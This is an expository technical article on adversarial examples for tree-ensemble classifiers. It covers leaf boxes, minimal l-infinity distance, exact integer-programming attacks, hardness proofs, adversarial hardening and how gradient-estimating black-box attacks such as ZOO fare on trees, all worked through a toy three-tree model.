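# Attacks on tree ensembles that use the tree structure, compared with generic black-box attacks

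## Tree ensembles and the smallest change that flips a prediction

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees and predicts a class from the total. Random forests and boosted trees are the common kinds. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016), which describes a popular boosting library, lists malware classification and ad click prediction among the uses of such models.

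In some of these jobs, an opponent tries to get around the model. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, give the example of spammers, who look for small, easy changes that will get their content past a filter. An adversarial example is a changed input that the model classifies differently from the original, and an attack is an algorithm that looks for one.

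Some attacks on tree ensembles use the structure of the trees, while others only query the model and observe its outputs. Using the structure should help, and we can measure how much by comparing how close each kind of attack comes to the smallest change to an input that flips the prediction. Defining that smallest change precisely requires understanding how trees divide the input space.

### How an ensemble classifies an input

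Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed value, the split threshold. An input starts at the root and moves to the left child if that feature is at or below the threshold, and to the right child otherwise, until it reaches a leaf. The number stored at that leaf is the tree's output.

Forests and boosted trees differ in how the trees come about. Forest training builds each tree independently on a subset of the data and features, and the trees then vote, as *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes. Boosting builds the trees in sequence: in the scheme of Chen and Guestrin, every round adds the tree that most reduces the remaining loss, given the trees already there. At prediction time the difference disappears. A vote is also a sum (let each leaf hold +1 or −1), so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness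 Verification of Tree-based Models*, cover both kinds with one formula for two classes:

$$f(x) = \text{sign}\,F(x), \qquad F(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v^{(k)}(x),$$

where $v^{(k)}(x)$ is the value of the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $k$. With more than two classes, each leaf can hold a vector with one entry per class, and the largest entry of the summed vectors decides.

A toy ensemble with three trees and two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can show most of the ways an attack can succeed or fail. It predicts class +1 if the trees' outputs sum to more than 0, and class −1 otherwise.

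| Tree | Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | $x_1 \le 4$ | −4 |
| A | A2 | $4 < x_1 \le 5$ | +2 |
| A | A3 | $5 < x_1 \le 6$ | −4 |
| A | A4 | $x_1 > 6$ | +2 |
| B | B1 | $x_2 \le 3$ and $x_1 \le -2$ | +3 |
| B | B2 | $x_2 \le 3$ and $x_1 > -2$ | −1 |
| B | B3 | $x_2 > 3$ | +3 |
| C | C1 | $x_1 \le 1$ | −1 |
| C | C2 | $x_1 > 1$ | +2 |

The input under attack is $x_0 = (0,0)$. It reaches A1, B2 and C1, so $F(x_0) = -4 - 1 - 1 = -6$ and the model puts it in class −1. For this input, an adversarial example is any point with a total above 0.

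### Leaf boxes and leaf tuples

The inputs that reach a given leaf fill an axis-aligned box. Chen and colleagues compute these boxes by walking down the tree. The root's box is the whole space, and each split cuts only one interval of the parent's box in two. In tree B, the first test cuts the plane at $x_2 = 3$, and a second test cuts the lower part at $x_1 = -2$. Every leaf box has the form $(l_1, r_1] \times \dots \times (l_d, r_d]$, where some ends can be infinite. Each interval includes its right end, if finite, but not its left end.

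In an ensemble, an input reaches one leaf per tree. The list of these leaves is the input's leaf tuple, and it determines the ensemble's total. The toy ensemble has 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 leaf tuples, but most are unreachable. C1 requires $x_1 \le 1$, while A2, A3 and A4 all require $x_1 > 4$, which rules out nine tuples. B1 and C2 also contradict each other, which rules out four more.

A tuple is valid if its leaf boxes have a point in common. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds whenever every two of the boxes overlap, so it is enough to check them in pairs. Along a single feature, each box is an interval. The largest left end and the smallest right end belong either to the same interval or to two that overlap, so the left end lies below the right end, and every interval contains the points between them. The same argument applies to each feature separately. Pairwise checks would not be enough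 for discs, since three discs can overlap in pairs and share no point.

These are the 11 valid tuples, each with the region it covers and that region's l-infinity distance from $x_0$, which is the largest change in any single feature needed to reach it.

| Leaf tuple | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total | Distance from $x_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B2, C1 | (−2, 1] | up to 3 | −6 | 0 |
| A1, B2, C2 | (1, 4] | up to 3 | −3 | 1 |
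| A1, B1, C1 | up to −2 | up to 3 | −2 | 2 |
| A1, B3, C1 | up to 1 | above 3 | −2 | 3 |
| **A1, B3, C2** | **(1, 4]** | **above 3** | **+1** | **3** |
| A2, B2, C2 | (4, 5] | up to 3 | +3 | 4 |
| A2, B3, C2 | (4, 5] | above 3 | +7 | 4 |
| A3, B2, C2 | (5, 6] | up to 3 | −3 | 5 |
| A3, B3, C2 | (5, 6] | above 3 | +1 | 5 |
| A4, B2, C2 | above 6 | up to 3 | +3 | 6 |
| A4, B3, C2 | above 6 | above 3 | +7 | 6 |

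Six of the eleven regions are adversarial, and the nearest of these is in bold. A person can list all the regions for three trees, but not for hundreds. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) count up to $L^T$ combinations of leaves for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each, although they found that most of these combinations are empty in random forests trained on real data.

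### Flat ground and sudden steps

The total is constant inside each region of the table. A small step from $x_0$ changes nothing at all, and a step across a threshold changes the total at once by a fixed amount. The derivative of $F$ with respect to the input is thus zero inside every region and undefined on the borders where the total jumps. (The "gradient" in gradient boosting is a different one. It is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the model's output, and training uses it to fit the next tree.)

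This rules out the usual way of attacking neural networks, which is to follow the gradient towards another class. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers used in cybersecurity, uses black-box attacks instead of the standard gradient methods on its forests and XGBoost models. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026) adds two boosted tree models to an intrusion detector partly because their flatness makes gradient directions computed against them largely uninformative.

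A model can resist gradient attacks merely because its gradients are useless, so this resistance doesn't show that the model is robust in general. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, warn that gradient-free attacks often break such defences. Kantchelian and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a handwritten-digit task, where they computed the smallest changes that flipped a prediction for several kinds of model, including a deep neural network and a support vector machine. The tree ensembles were the most brittle, despite competitive accuracy.

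Even an attacker who can see the total can be misled by it. From $x_0$, moving left past −2 raises the total from −6 to −2, while moving right past 1 raises it only to −3, yet there is no adversarial region anywhere to the left.

### The minimal adversarial distance

The l-infinity distance between $x_0$ and $x_0 + \delta$ is $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.3 can change every feature by up to 0.3 at once, so the measure favours many small changes over one large one. It requires features on a common scale, and experimenters usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the measure is useless for binary features, since any change gives a distance of exactly 1.

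The minimal adversarial distance of an input is

$$r^* = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x_0+\delta) \neq f(x_0).$$

Because $f$ is constant on each tuple's region, the search can run over regions instead of points. The distance from $x_0$ to a region is the largest gap, over all features, between $x_0$ and the region's interval, where the gap is zero if $x_0$ is inside the interval. Computing it takes one pass over the features (*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees*, 2020). For the tuple A1, B3, C2, the intervals are $(1, 4]$ and $(3, \infty)$ and the gaps are 1 and 3, so the distance is 3. No adversarial region in the table is closer, so $r^* = 3$.

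No point attains this minimum. At $(1.5, 3)$ the second feature equals tree B's threshold, so the input still goes left and the total is −3. At $(1.5, 3.001)$ the total is +1. Adversarial examples exist at every distance above 3 but not at 3 or less, so $r^*$ is an infimum, which their distances can approach arbitrarily closely but never reach. One way to approach it is to set $x_1$ just above 1 and $x_2$ just above 3, but any $x_1$ above 1 and up to 3 works equally well, because this measure counts only the larger of the two changes.

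Authors differ on which side of the interval is open. Kantchelian and colleagues write their tests as $x < \tau$, so an input on the threshold fails the test and takes the other branch. Under that rule, $(1, 3)$ would itself be adversarial and would attain the value 3, but the same problem would arise for inputs that approach a box from above. The value of $r^*$ is the same under both rules, and an implementation only has to move slightly past the threshold. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) does this in one of its search procedures by adding a small constant to the open end of the interval.

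For a single tree, $r^*$ is easy to find because it is the smallest distance from $x_0$ to a leaf with the other label. Chen and colleagues compute it in time proportional to the size of the tree. Ensembles are harder because the prediction flips only when the sum of the trees' outputs changes sign. Taken alone, trees A, B and C change sign at distances 4, 2 and 1 from $x_0$, but the ensemble changes sign at distance 3. For ensembles in general the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most methods compute only an upper or a lower bound on $r^*$.

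### What a bound proves

Any adversarial example gives an upper bound on $r^*$. Suppose an attack on the toy ensemble returns $(4.5, 0)$, where the total is +3. Then $r^*$ is at most 4.5. The distance ratio is the distance found divided by $r^*$, so an optimal attack has a ratio of 1. Here the ratio is 1.5. Sliding the point back towards $x_1 = 4$ lowers it to about 1.33, and lowering it further requires moving to a different region.

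A lower bound needs a proof that covers every point within some radius, and verification methods produce such proofs. For the toy ensemble, the proof can be done by hand. Within distance 3, $x_1$ is at most 3, so tree A gives −4. Trees B and C must then contribute more than 4 to push the total above 0, which requires +3 from B and +2 from C. Tree C gives +2 only when $x_1$ is above 1. That excludes leaf B1, so the +3 must come from B3, which needs $x_2$ above 3 and is therefore out of range. No adversarial example exists within distance 3, so $r^* \ge 3$. Since there are adversarial examples at distances arbitrarily close to 3, this proves that $r^* = 3$ without any table.

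A failed attack gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the smallest change that flips the prediction. In the square of points within distance 3.5 of $x_0$, adversarial examples fill 1.25 of 49 units of area, about 2.6%. A search that draws 20 random points from the square finds no adversarial example roughly 60% of the time, so its failure doesn't show that $x_0$ is safe. A failed proof is also inconclusive, since an input that fails the quick safety test of Andriushchenko and Hein may be either vulnerable or safe.

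Many experiments fix a radius $\epsilon$ and count errors instead of measuring distances, which reverses the upper and lower bounds. Andriushchenko and Hein define the robust test error at radius $\epsilon$ as the share of test inputs whose smallest misclassifying change is at most $\epsilon$, including inputs the model already gets wrong, whose distance is zero. Each successful attack within the radius shows that an input belongs in that share, so an attack's success rate at $\epsilon$ is a lower bound on the robust error. Each proof of safety rules an input out, so proofs give an upper bound. If an attack succeeds on 40% of the inputs and a verifier proves 50% safe, the robust error lies between 40% and 50%, because the status of the other 10% is unknown.

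Yang and colleagues score each attack by the mean distance of its adversarial examples over 100 correctly classified inputs. Each distance is an upper bound on $r^*$ for that input, so the mean distance is an upper bound on the mean of $r^*$. A smaller mean is better for the attack. A large mean may come from a robust model or from a weak attack, and the mean alone is not enough to tell which.

### Levels of access

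Yang and colleagues define the black-box setting as one where the adversary can only query the classifier on inputs of its choice. In the white-box setting, the adversary has full access to the model, including its structure and parameters. For a tree ensemble, this means all the thresholds and leaf values.

Black-box attacks also differ in what a query returns. A decision-based attack gets only the predicted label, while a score-based attack also gets the numerical output. In the toy ensemble, the points $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ both have the label −1, so a decision-based attacker cannot distinguish them. A score-based attacker gets −6 and −3 and can infer that a threshold lies between the points. A white-box attacker can read the threshold at 1 directly from tree C. Some attacks also need training data, which Zhang and colleagues list as a separate requirement.

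A generic black-box attack assumes nothing about the kind of model it queries. A tree-aware attack reads the splits and leaf values and searches over leaf boxes, so it needs white-box access, which real spammers seldom have. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately leave the attacker's information unlimited because they want to measure the robustness of the model itself, regardless of what a particular opponent knows. This is the right choice for estimating $r^*$ because $r^*$ depends only on the model and the input, and extra information can only help an attack get closer to it.

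### Standard and robustly trained models

The same attack can look strong on one model and weak on another, depending largely on how the models were trained. Standard training optimises only for accuracy, while robust training also optimises for resistance to small input changes. For example, Kantchelian and colleagues add adversarial examples to the training data in each round of boosting. Andriushchenko and Hein choose splits and leaf values to minimise an upper bound on the loss under the worst allowed change.

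Robust training can greatly reduce a tree ensemble's error under attack. On images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, Andriushchenko and Hein report that standard boosted trees misclassify 0.4% of unchanged test images, but 89.6% when an adversary may shift each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their robustly trained trees misclassify 0.7% of unchanged images and 3.8% under the same attack. The gain is smaller on the cod-rna dataset. When each feature may shift by up to 0.025, robust training lowers the error under attack from 37.6% to 21.3%, but it doubles the error on unchanged data from 3.4% to 6.9%.

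The split thresholds explain much of this. More than 80% of the pixels in these images are fully black or fully white. Standard training put many thresholds close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change to such a pixel can cross them. Robust training put almost all of them between 0.3 and 0.7, where a change of 0.3 does not. This widens the leaf boxes around a typical image and increases $r^*$, so even an optimal attack returns a larger distance on the robust model. Judging an attack therefore requires dividing its distance by $r^*$ for the same model and inputs.

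## Exact search with integer programming

We can solve the toy example by listing its eleven regions in a table, but a thousand trees have too many regions to list. Kantchelian and colleagues instead describe the regions with linear constraints on yes-or-no variables and use a general-purpose solver to search them all without listing them. If the solver finishes, it returns the nearest adversarial region and a proof that no other is nearer, so the upper and lower bounds on $r^*$ meet.

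The description is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Its objective and constraints are linear, and some of its variables must be whole numbers.

### Why a fast exact method is unlikely

Kantchelian and colleagues show that the search is hard in general by reducing 3-SAT to it. A 3-SAT instance is a list of clauses such as "u or not v or w", each joining three variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

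The reduction turns each variable into a feature, where values up to 0.5 mean false and larger values mean true. For each of the $m$ clauses, it builds a tree of depth at most 3 that tests the clause's three variables in turn and outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. For "u or not v or w", the output is 0 only when u is false, v is true and w is false. The tree outputs sum to $m$ only if every clause is true. The model predicts class +1 if the sum reaches $m$, and class −1 otherwise.

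Setting every feature to 0 makes every variable false. If the model puts this input in class +1, the formula is satisfiable. If not, the adversarial examples for this input are exactly the choices of values that satisfy the formula, so an algorithm that always finds an adversarial example when one exists also solves 3-SAT. Checking a proposed adversarial example takes only one pass down each tree, so deciding whether one exists within a given distance is in NP. Together with the reduction from 3-SAT, this makes the problem NP-complete.

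In this proof, any satisfying assignment sets at least one variable to true, so $r^*$ is 0.5 if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise no adversarial example exists. An attack guaranteed to come within a fixed multiple of $r^*$, however large, would have to distinguish these two cases. No fast attack can therefore give such a guarantee on all tree ensembles unless 3-SAT has a fast algorithm.

Related problems are also hard. Mišić (2017) proves in *Optimization of Tree Ensembles* that finding the input with the highest output is NP-hard, even when the input doesn't have to stay close to an original. The survey *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) lists ensembles among the hard cases and single decision trees among the few easy ones. These are all worst-case results, and a model trained on real data may be much easier to search than one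 constructed to encode a logic problem.

### Variables for splits and leaves

The MILP has one binary variable for each distinct split condition, equal to 1 if the changed input meets the condition and 0 otherwise. Trees that use the same condition share its variable. The toy ensemble has six conditions. Let $p_{-2}, p_1, p_4, p_5, p_6$ stand for $x_1 \le -2$, $x_1 \le 1$ and so on, and let $q_3$ stand for $x_2 \le 3$.

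An input with $x_1 \le 1$ also has $x_1 \le 4$, so the variables for one feature must follow the order of their thresholds:

$$p_{-2} \le p_1 \le p_4 \le p_5 \le p_6.$$

Five binary variables have 32 settings, but only six of these obey the ordering, one for each interval into which the thresholds cut $x_1$.

Each leaf also has a variable, equal to 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf. The leaf variables of a tree add up to 1. At every internal node, the variables of the leaves under the left branch add up to at most the node's split variable, and those under the right branch add up to at most 1 minus it. Tree B tests $x_2 \le 3$ and then, on the left, $x_1 \le -2$, so its constraints are

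$$b_1 + b_2 \le q_3, \quad b_3 \le 1 - q_3, \quad b_1 \le p_{-2}, \quad b_2 \le 1 - p_{-2}, \quad b_1 + b_2 + b_3 = 1.$$

At the original input, $q_3 = 1$ and $p_{-2} = 0$. This forces $b_3$ and $b_1$ to 0, so $b_2$ must be 1. Tree C needs only $c_1 \le p_1$, $c_2 \le 1 - p_1$ and $c_1 + c_2 = 1$. If tree A tests the thresholds 4, 5 and 6 in turn, it gives

$$a_1 \le p_4, \quad a_2 + a_3 + a_4 \le 1 - p_4, \quad a_2 \le p_5, \quad a_3 + a_4 \le 1 - p_5, \quad a_3 \le p_6, \quad a_4 \le 1 - p_6,$$

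and again the four variables add up to 1. Once the split variables are whole numbers, the leaf variables have no freedom left.

The program needs the ordering constraints. Without them, a solver could set $p_{-2} = 1$ and $p_1 = 0$, which means that $x_1$ is at most −2 and also above 1. It could then combine leaves A1, B1 and C2, whose total is +1, and return an "adversarial example" that no input matches.

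The misclassification constraint requires the total to change sign:

$$-4a_1 + 2a_2 - 4a_3 + 2a_4 + 3b_1 - b_2 + 3b_3 - c_1 + 2c_2 \ge 1.$$

Solvers don't accept strict inequalities, but the totals in the toy example are whole numbers, so "at least 1" means the same as "above 0". Kantchelian and colleagues count a total of exactly 0 as class +1, which lets them write "at least 0".

An ensemble of $T$ trees with depth at most $J$ needs at most $T(2^J - 1)$ split variables and $T\,2^J$ leaf variables. For 1,000 trees of depth 4, this is at most 15,000 split variables and 16,000 leaf variables. The program is therefore at most a small factor larger than the model. It is hard to solve because there are so many ways to set the variables.

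### The distance as a linear objective

The gap between the original $x_1 = 0$ and each interval of $x_1$ is a constant:

| Interval of $x_1$ | up to −2 | (−2, 1] | (1, 4] | (4, 5] | (5, 6] | above 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The difference $p_4 - p_1$ equals 1 if the changed $x_1$ lies in $(1, 4]$ and 0 if it lies anywhere else, and the other intervals work in the same way. Multiplying each difference by its gap and adding up gives the gap of the chosen interval as a linear expression:

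$$g_1 = 2p_{-2} + 1(p_4 - p_1) + 4(p_5 - p_4) + 5(p_6 - p_5) + 6(1 - p_6), \qquad g_2 = 3(1 - q_3).$$

The l-infinity distance is the larger of $g_1$ and $g_2$. A maximum isn't linear, but a linear program can represent it with one extra variable $z$. The program minimises $z$ subject to $z \ge g_1$ and $z \ge g_2$, so at the optimum $z$ equals the larger gap. More features add more such constraints, but there is still only one $z$. If the goal is to minimise the sum of the changes instead, the objective becomes $g_1 + g_2$.

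One solution to the toy example is $p_{-2} = p_1 = 0$, $p_4 = p_5 = p_6 = 1$ and $q_3 = 0$. The gaps are then 1 and 3, so $z = 3$. The active leaves are A1, B3 and C2, and their total of +1 makes the solution valid.

No setting does better, for the same reason as in the proof by hand. With $z$ below 3, only leaves B1 and C2 together could make the total positive. That combination requires $p_{-2} = 1$ and $p_1 = 0$, which the ordering constraint forbids. The program therefore returns 3, which is $r^*$.

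### Stepping past a threshold

A distance of exactly 3 doesn't flip the prediction, because $x_2 = 3$ still goes left in tree B. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore add a small guard value to move the input slightly past the threshold. With a guard of 0.0001, the toy attack moves $x_2$ to 3.0001 and reports a distance of 3.0001. The reported distance exceeds $r^*$ by at most the guard, which is negligible in most experiments.

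The guard can cause errors when thresholds are very close together. If another tree split $x_2$ at 3.00005, a step to 3.0001 would cross both thresholds and reach a leaf that the solution did not include. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe how this problem arises in practice in *RobustTrees*, a public implementation of the attack. XGBoost exports thresholds with at most 8 digits, and two thresholds can differ by less than this precision. Rounding the thresholds to the nearest 0.000001 helps, but the guard must then be smaller than 0.0000005.

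When a step across a threshold is very small and the input is not rounded, XGBoost's own prediction function sometimes fails to detect the crossing, and the label stays the same. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a separate prediction function that works from the exported trees. An example that passes only their check is adversarial for the exported trees but not for the running library, so its distance is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance only for those trees.

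The same implementation extends the attack to more than two classes, which the original program could not handle. It targets every class other than the predicted one.

### Rules that link features

Real inputs often have to follow rules that a distance measure doesn't capture. For example, a customer record might have one feature per country, with only one switched on, so an attack that switches on two would produce an impossible record. The attacker can prevent this by adding one linear constraint to the integer program.

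Suppose that in the toy example $x_1 > 1$ and $x_2 > 3$ cannot both hold. The constraint

$$(1 - p_1) + (1 - q_3) \le 1$$

expresses this. It removes the region A1, B3, C2, and the solver now returns 4, using A2, B2 and C2. Such rules can only raise the minimum, because they take options away from the attacker.

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, use this flexibility to find counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that would have given a person a different decision, such as a higher income that would have secured a loan. Mathematically, this is the same search as an attack. Their program can hold some features fixed and allow others to change in only one direction, so that an explanation never requires someone to become younger.

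### How the solver finds and proves the minimum

Kantchelian and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains the solver's main method, branch-and-bound. The solver starts by dropping the requirement that variables be whole numbers. The resulting problem, the linear-programming relaxation, is much easier to solve. Its minimum can't be higher than the true minimum, because every solution of the original program is still allowed.

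For the toy program, the relaxation has a minimum of 1.8. The solution sets $q_3 = 0.4$, so tree B is 40% in leaf B2 and 60% in leaf B3, and tree A is split between A1 and A2. No input can be in two leaves of the same tree, but the minimum is still a lower bound, so $r^* \ge 1.8$.

The solver then picks a fractional variable and splits the problem in two. Suppose it picks $q_3$:

- With $q_3 = 0$, the second feature must exceed 3. The relaxation has a minimum of 3, and a whole-number solution attains it. This solution becomes the incumbent, the best one so far.
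- With $q_3 = 1$, the relaxation still has fractional values, but its minimum is also 3. Nothing in this half can beat the incumbent, so the solver discards it without splitting further.

This completes the proof that the minimum is 3. On a large ensemble, the solver may have to split repeatedly, and the number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

### Which models were easiest to evade

The exact method made it possible to compare the robustness of tree ensembles with that of other models. Kantchelian and colleagues compared models trained to tell 2 from 6 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The training set had 11,876 images of 28 × 28 pixels, with grey values scaled to between 0 and 1.

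Their boosted model had 1,000 trees of depth at most 4. They also trained a random forest, two linear models, an ensemble that takes the maximum of several linear classifiers, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, and a neural network with three hidden layers. For the attack, they selected 100 test images that all the models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image under four distances: the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes, the Euclidean distance and the l-infinity distance.

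The tree ensembles ranked as the least robust models on all four distances. The support vector machine appeared to be the hardest to evade.

Under the l-infinity distance, the solver found exact minima for the trees, the linear models and the maximum ensemble. For the neural network and the support vector machine, Kantchelian and colleagues used only gradient descent, which gives upper bounds, so a better attack might have found smaller changes. They didn't attempt the changed-pixel distance for these two models. On these images, the trees therefore certainly rank below the linear models, but only probably below the neural network. The experiment also covers only one pair of digits.

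### Symbolic prediction

Exact solutions took from a few seconds to 30 minutes per image. This is acceptable for 100 images, but hardening a model by training it on adversarial examples takes hundreds of thousands of them. For this purpose, Kantchelian and colleagues developed a second algorithm that is faster but doesn't guarantee an optimal solution.

The algorithm uses coordinate descent. At each step, it changes the single feature that moves the total furthest towards the other class, until the label flips or it reaches its limit on the number of changed features. It aims to change few features, regardless of how much each one changes.

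Finding the best feature is the slow part. A naive search would rerun the whole ensemble for each of the 784 pixels. Symbolic prediction avoids this because changing one feature affects a tree only if the input's current path through that tree tests the feature. The algorithm follows the path and, at each node, works out which leaf the input would reach if the tested feature alone crossed the threshold. It credits the difference in output to that feature. A single pass over the trees gives the effect of changing any one feature.

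For $T$ trees of depth $J$ and $n$ features, this takes on the order of $TJ^2 + n$ computational steps instead of $nTJ$. With 1,000 trees of depth 4 and 784 pixels, that is about 17,000 steps instead of 3.1 million. An early draft of the paper applies this to 18 step sizes, one at a time, ranging from 1/256 to 1 in both directions.

In the toy example, where the total starts at −6, the possible single changes are:

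| Change | Tree A | Tree B | Tree C | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ to −2 or below | 0 | +4 | 0 | −2 |
| $x_1$ into (1, 4] | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| $x_1$ into (4, 5] | +6 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| $x_1$ into (5, 6] | 0 | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| $x_1$ above 6 | +6 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| $x_2$ above 3 | 0 | +4 | 0 | −2 |

Two of the changes flip the label, and the smaller one moves $x_1$ just above 4. The attack stops there, having changed one feature, the fewest possible. The $l_\infty$ distance of this change is 4, so the distance ratio is 1.33. Reaching the nearest region under $l_\infty$ requires changing both features, and neither of those changes flips the label alone. The distance found is a valid upper bound on $r^*$, but the algorithm did not minimise $l_\infty$ distance.

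### Hardening against the wrong distance

Kantchelian and colleagues used the fast algorithm to make boosted trees more robust. In the published version of their paper, they did this during each round of boosting, while in the early draft they retrained the complete model 60 times. Before each retraining, they used the algorithm to attack all 11,876 training images, changing at most 10 pixels in each, and added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels.

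This worked well against attacks of the same kind. In the draft, the median number of pixels an attacker must change rose from 8 to 30, and the model made fewer errors on unchanged test images. However, the hardened model was weaker than the original under the l-infinity distance and the other two distances.

A likely reason is that the training examples contained large changes to a few pixels. Training on them kept the model from depending on any small group of pixels, but it did not move thresholds away from common pixel values. An l-infinity attacker can change every pixel slightly and cross many such thresholds at once.

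Hardening also made the exact search slower. For models from the later rounds of retraining, the solver could take several hours to find the fewest pixels that flip a prediction, while the fast algorithm found a good adversarial example in less than a second.

### What a solver delivers when it stops early

An unfinished run still bounds $r^*$ from above and below. The incumbent is a real adversarial example, so its distance is an upper bound. The lower bound is the smallest relaxation value among the open subproblems. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* explains that the true minimum always lies between these two bounds, which the solver prints as it runs.

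Suppose the toy search stops after solving the half with $q_3 = 0$. The incumbent has distance 3. The other half is still open, and the only lower bound on its minimum is 1.8, from the first relaxation. The result is $1.8 \le r^* \le 3$, a gap that solving one more relaxation would have closed.

A good starting solution, which even a rough attack can supply, speeds this up because the solver can immediately discard every subproblem whose relaxation is no better. In the toy example, the point that coordinate descent finds would let the solver discard any subproblem with a relaxation value above 4.

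Using the Euclidean distance makes the objective quadratic and the program harder to solve. For the boosted trees and the maximum ensemble, the solver always reached the one-hour limit set by Kantchelian and colleagues, so they used the best solution it had found, which gives an upper bound on the true distance. These bounds are enough to support ranking the boosted trees last, behind the linear models, whose Euclidean distances are exact, because the trees' true distances can't be larger than the bounds. Upper bounds alone could not show that hardening raised the number of pixels an attacker must change, but the draft has exact values for that number.

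The lower bound is often far less useful than the upper one. Chen and colleagues measured how tight the first relaxation is, before any branching, by averaging over 500 test images for each of two boosted models that tell 2 from 6:

| Model | Relaxation | Exact $r^*$ | Time for relaxation | Time for exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.016 | 0.057 | 11.6 s | 23.0 s |
| Robustly trained | 0.039 | 0.313 | 40.0 s | 91.5 s |

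The relaxation gives a lower bound that is only 28% of the true distance for the standard model and 12% for the robust one, yet it takes almost half as long as solving the problem exactly. Branching raises this low bound over time, so a solver that stops early can have a good adversarial example without a bound tight enough to prove that it is good.

### Faster exact programs since 2016

Many different programs can describe the same set of regions, and some are much easier to solve. A tight relaxation helps most, since it lets the solver discard subproblems sooner. Mišić uses split and leaf variables in a similar way and proves that the result is tighter than a standard alternative. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) gives a program that is ideal for a single tree, meaning that the corners of its relaxation are whole-number solutions. This property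 doesn't hold for several trees, because their splits must be consistent across trees.

Reducing the number of binary variables also helps. Parmentier and Vidal use one binary variable per level of each tree. The variable records whether the input goes left or right at that level. A model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 then needs 4,000 binary variables instead of up to 15,000.

Sometimes it is enough to know whether an adversarial example exists within a radius $\epsilon$, without finding the exact minimum. The constraint $z \le \epsilon$ can then replace the objective. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) notes that this version is potentially much easier.

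*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compares the mixed-integer linear program (MILP) of Parmentier and Vidal with constraint programming, which works directly with the interval each feature falls in and repeatedly removes intervals that cannot lead to a solution. On ten datasets, with 100 trees of depth 5, both methods found the minimum and proved it optimal for more than 99% of inputs within 15 minutes. On random forests whose trees output class probabilities, the median time per dataset ranged from 6 to 62 seconds for the MILP and from 1 to 12 seconds for constraint programming. Both methods also give a lower bound on the minimum if they stop early.

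These times are for minimising the sum of the changes, and Khouna and colleagues did not test the l-infinity distance. Their standard models also have a tenth as many trees as the 2016 boosted model.

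## Generic black-box attacks applied to trees

Unlike the integer program, which needs every threshold and leaf value in the ensemble, a generic black-box attack needs only the model's outputs for the inputs it queries, so the same code can attack a forest, a neural network or any other model that classifies lists of numbers. The four attacks below come from work on neural networks for images, whose output usually changes gradually with the input. A tree ensemble's output changes in jumps, which causes problems for all four. Like any attack, they give only upper bounds on $r^*$.

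### Estimating a gradient from scores

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, is a score-based attack that imitates gradient descent without access to gradients. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, minimise

$$J(x) = \|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c\,L(x),$$

where $c$ is a weight and $L$ measures how strongly the model still prefers the original class. It is the log-probability of that class minus the log-probability of the best other class, cut off at zero once the label flips.

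The attack picks a feature $i$ at random, queries the model slightly to either side of the current value, and estimates the slope:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x - h e_i)}{2h}, \qquad h = 0.0001,$$

where $e_i$ is a change of 1 in feature $i$ alone. It then moves the feature downhill, using Adam, a standard rule that sets the step from a running average of past slopes. Each slope costs two queries. For a colour image of 299 × 299 pixels, a full gradient would cost 536,406, so the attack updates only a small batch of pixels at a time. On neural networks, this worked about as well as a leading white-box attack that used the true gradient.

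In the toy ensemble, the search starts at $x_0 = (0,0)$. The total is −6 at both $x_1 = 0.0001$ and $x_1 = -0.0001$, and the distance term is also the same at both points, so the estimated slope is exactly zero. The same happens for $x_2$. With both slopes at zero, Adam takes no step, so the attack never leaves $x_0$, however many queries it makes.

Away from $x_0$, the slope of the distance term only pulls the search back towards $x_0$. The model contributes to the estimate only if the two probes lie on opposite sides of a threshold. At $x_1 = 1$, for example, the probes return totals of −3 and −6, so the estimated slope of the total is 15,000. Inputs this close to a threshold are rare unless the thresholds are very dense.

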